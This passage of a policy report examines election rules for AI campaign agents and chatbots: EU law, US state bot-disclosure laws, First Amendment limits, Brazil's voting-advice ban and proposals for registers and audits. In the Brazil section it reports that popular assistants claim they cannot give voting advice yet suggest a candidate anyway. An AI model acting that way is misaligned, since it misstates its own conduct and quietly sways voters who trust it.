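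Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over failures in its ad repository. But enforcement is slow and can take longer than most election campaigns. The shopping platform Temu paid its first fine about two years after its designation.

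### What the AI Act adds

The strictest tier of the Digital Services Act covers services with huge audiences, so a campaign vendor with 25,000 conversations is far too small for it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 can apply to such a vendor because it regulates systems by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. A texting agent sold as a way to win votes fits that description. The list excludes tools whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes. A program that drafts leaflets for staff to edit is harder to classify, because voters read the edited version.

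The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, build it to log events automatically, arrange for human oversight and register it in a public EU database. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is longer than most campaigns last. The Act requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not explicitly require an election agent to store every word.

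The database also has a gap, because parties and campaign groups need not register their use of a high-risk system, although public authorities must. An entry names the provider and the system's purpose, and summarises the data it uses and how it works. A reader could therefore learn that a vendor sells a persuasion agent, but not which parties have bought it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. EU legislators have postponed their start from the Act's original date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

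General assistants mostly fall outside the high-risk category because their makers do not intend them to influence votes. The EU's advertising law also depends on purpose, so it does not cover an accidental slant. However, a vendor that turns a general model into a campaign agent takes on the provider's duties itself.

Since August 2026, people who interact directly with an AI system must be told that it is one, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The rule covers both campaign agents and forum bots, but it does not require disclosure of the sponsor's name. For a campaign agent run by a paid vendor, the label required by Regulation 2024/900 should name the sponsor.

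The Act has separate rules for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which is the risk that a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, for instance through personalised deception. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories send their detailed findings to the Commission's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary. The findings concern what a model could do and would not reveal what any campaign had used it for.

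### Bot laws in California and North Dakota

The California and North Dakota statutes are much narrower than Javaid reports. According to Javaid, campaigns in both states must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it also intends to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. If an agent calls itself Sam, never mentions that it is software, and describes a candidate's rent policy accurately, its sponsor could argue that it has not broken this law because it misleads voters only about its identity. A clear statement that Sam is a bot removes liability altogether.

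California's bot law may also not cover private text messages. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the law's definition of a bot as an "automated online account", and "online" refers to public-facing websites and apps. The law applies more clearly to an undisclosed bot on Reddit, but enforcing it would require finding out who runs the bot.

A stricter bill would have required bots to identify themselves when they first contact someone, which is closer to the rule Javaid describes. The California Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee shelved it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) summarises a September 2026 California law that requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose that a customer service chatbot isn't human whenever a reasonable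 person could be misled. Prosecutors need not show an intent to deceive, so in this respect the state's rules are stricter for a large bank's chatbot than for a candidate's.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires the words "This content generated by artificial intelligence" on political material that uses AI to impersonate a human visually or audibly, but exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text. The exemption apparently covers written replies from most campaign texting agents, though a cloned voice on the telephone still needs the disclaimer.

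House Bill 1204, another North Dakota law, may matter more for these agents. It extended the state's ban on false information in political ads to text messages and phone calls, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). Both laws took effect on 1 August 2025. A texting agent's false promise might therefore be illegal even where the agent doesn't have to disclose that it is a bot, but a prosecutor would still need a copy of the message.

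New Jersey is considering a bill that does cover text, Assembly Bill 4729. It would require a chatbot that gives voters information about an election, or about a candidate's record or policies, to disclose that it is generative AI before delivering the content. National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) gives the penalties as $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for later ones. As the Review summarises it, the bill would not require the chatbot to disclose who is behind it. The bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 11 May 2026, the latest step recorded in LegiList's *A 4729* (2026).

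### First Amendment limits

American legislators who want to require more than a notice are constrained by the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. In 2018, Maryland tried to require websites with at least 100,000 monthly American visitors to publish who had bought each political ad and for how much, and to keep further records for state inspectors. The law covered newspapers' websites, and several newspapers sued.

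In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled for the newspapers that had challenged Maryland's law. The court objected that the law burdened those who carry political ads instead of those who pay for them. A campaign wants its message heard despite the paperwork, but a website that earns little from political ads may drop them. Google had already done so in Maryland. The court also thought the law poorly suited to countering foreign interference, since Russian operatives in 2016 had relied heavily on unpaid social media posts. The ruling protects the newspapers that sued and leaves open whether Maryland could apply the law to a company like Facebook.

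Later court rulings on disclosure have been mixed. In September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. In December 2024, a Washington state appeals court upheld a penalty of about $24.6 million against Meta for failing to provide political ad records that people had requested.

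Disclosure by sponsors has stronger legal support. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld rules requiring those who pay for election ads to identify themselves. Requiring a campaign's agent to name its sponsor would closely resemble those rules.

Making a campaign publish its agent's full instructions would be legally riskier. In *AFL-CIO v. FEC* (2003), a federal appeals court rejected a policy of releasing internal campaign plans that election officials had collected during an investigation, because publication could help opponents and discourage political activity. An instruction not to mention the rent cap to landlords is that kind of plan. Keeping the instructions sealed would reduce the problem but not remove it. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially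 report their major donors to the state, which had collected far more names than it used.

A law requiring OpenAI to publish an assessment of its own political bias would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the assessment would be much like the reports in the X case.

### Brazil's ban on voting advice

In March 2026, about seven months before its general election, Brazil's top electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, accepts that the problem was real but calls the ban too broad. Existing online voting aids mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot can explain a ballot at whatever level a person needs, and many people who would never look for a voting aid already use chatbots.

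The ban's advantage is that it doesn't depend on a sponsor or a payment, so it covers ordinary assistants that advertising law misses. But the boundary of "advice" is unclear. A chatbot might decline to recommend anyone, then list four candidates' rent policies and identify the only one that matches what the user wants. Erikson found that popular assistants often state that they cannot give voting advice but suggest a candidate anyway. A ban also produces no record, so someone still has to test whether chatbots comply.

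Erikson would instead make companies write internal policies on elections and have independent auditors assess both the policies and the quality of the advice. Few voters would read the results, but journalists might, as they did after the Dutch data protection authority's test. In later work, before the March 2026 municipal elections, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about the local ones. Audits could check for this, whereas a ban would have stopped the advice without revealing that it was skewed.

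### Treating a chatbot as a campaign expense

Canada already limits campaign spending, and *Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's policy brief for the Montreal institute Mila, proposes fitting chatbots into that system. Canada's election authority regulates an online message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a "placement cost", meaning a charge for ad space or for access to an audience. A persuasive chatbot on a party's own website has no placement cost, so it needs no line naming the party that authorised it and does not appear in any platform's ad registry.

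Lin's first step would need no new law. The authority could announce that paying another website to host a chatbot, or paying a distributor for each conversation, counts as a placement cost. Campaigns would also list their chatbot expenses separately, including development, computing and supervision. The cost of developing a chatbot used during an election would count towards the spending limit even if the campaign had paid it earlier.

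Expense reports are a poor guide to how many people a campaign reaches with AI, because AI conversations are cheap. If each conversation cost two cents in computing, 25,000 of them would add only $500 to the campaign's reported expenses. Spending limits would therefore restrain a chatbot much less than they restrain television advertising, where airtime is expensive.

The rest of the proposal would require legislation. Every partisan chatbot would have to show, all year round, that it is AI and who sponsors it. During election periods, sponsors would also have to keep basic details of where it operates and a written "instruction set" for the authorities to see on request. The instruction set would cover what the chatbot may promote, which claims and topics are off limits, and when it must refer something to a person.

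This duty is lightweight, as Lin says. The instruction set is the sponsor's description of the rules, which need not match the text given to the model. The sponsor identifies the AI service only "at a high level", so the disclosure would not distinguish two versions of GPT-4o that differed in accuracy. Because the proposal does not require conversation logs, an investigator could compare the stated rules only with messages that voters handed over, and could not find the 25 landlords in the earlier example.

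### Universal libraries and a register of agents

The Knight First Amendment Institute's standard for universal ad transparency would put every digital ad in a public library, much as Article 39 does for the largest services in the EU, so nobody would have to decide which ads are political. The library would still cover only paid ads. It could show an ad inviting people to chat with a candidate's AI agent, but not what the agent then told them.

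A public register of campaign agents would require the sponsor to file its own name, the vendor's name, the agent's telephone numbers or web addresses, and the model version before the first conversation. The sponsor could later add how many people had replied. The AI Act's database will contain some of this information, supplied by vendors. If the register also covered campaigns, a voter who received an anonymous text could look up the number, and a researcher would know which agents to study. Like an ad library, the register would depend on sponsors telling the truth.

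| Proposal | Campaign agent | Ad in ChatGPT | General assistant | Undisclosed forum bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian brief | AI and sponsor notices, expenses, instruction set | Existing advertising rules | Not covered, unless a campaign deploys it | Notices required, but the sponsor can ignore them |
| Universal ad library | Only paid links to the agent | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless someone pays to promote the posts |
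| Public register of agents | Covered | Not needed | Not covered | Covered only if the sponsor registers |
| Independent audits of voting advice | Not the main target | Could check for advertisers' influence on answers | Covered | Not covered |

### Costs, withdrawals and open models

A register designed for a vendor with 25,000 conversations would burden a transit board candidate who adds a cheap chatbot to her website. She might remove the chatbot rather than risk a fine, and voters would lose a useful source of information. Exempting campaigns below a minimum number of conversations would spare her the paperwork, while the notice naming her would add almost no work. Publishing a chatbot's instructions only after the election would protect a campaign's plans from its opponents, but voters would learn of a misleading instruction too late to consider it when voting.

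Lin would exempt news organisations, individual voters acting non-commercially and genuine academic research. The research exemption would need conditions, such as consent or prompt disclosure afterwards. Without them, it could have covered one of the clearest known cases of hidden AI persuasion, in which a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments on Reddit.

Companies may also withdraw rather than comply. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU, and Erikson advises countries that copy the EU's rules to work out with platforms in advance how to apply them. This risk is lower for duties on sponsors, because a party cannot withdraw from politics, and higher for duties on model providers. OpenAI already forbids public-facing campaign chatbots, and if other companies did the same to avoid record-keeping, vendors would switch to models they can run themselves. If general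 assistants refused political questions, the effect would be the same as Brazil's ban, even though no law required it.

Openly available models are the hardest problem for rules that rely on a provider's records, because no outside provider has to see the conversations. Lin acknowledges that people anywhere in the world can use such models to campaign cheaply. A rule that makes sponsors keep logs still binds parties and known vendors, which have reputations and money to lose, but it does nothing about sponsors who intend to stay hidden.

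Texting agents are easier to block than other bots, whichever model they use, because their messages have to travel over a telephone network. American carriers already expect political groups to verify their identity before sending mass texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. A state could require a registration number for the agent at the same stage and have carriers refuse unregistered senders, although *McManus* suggests that carriers might challenge a heavier duty to publish records. A forum bot can open a free account under an invented name, so the forum would have to detect it.
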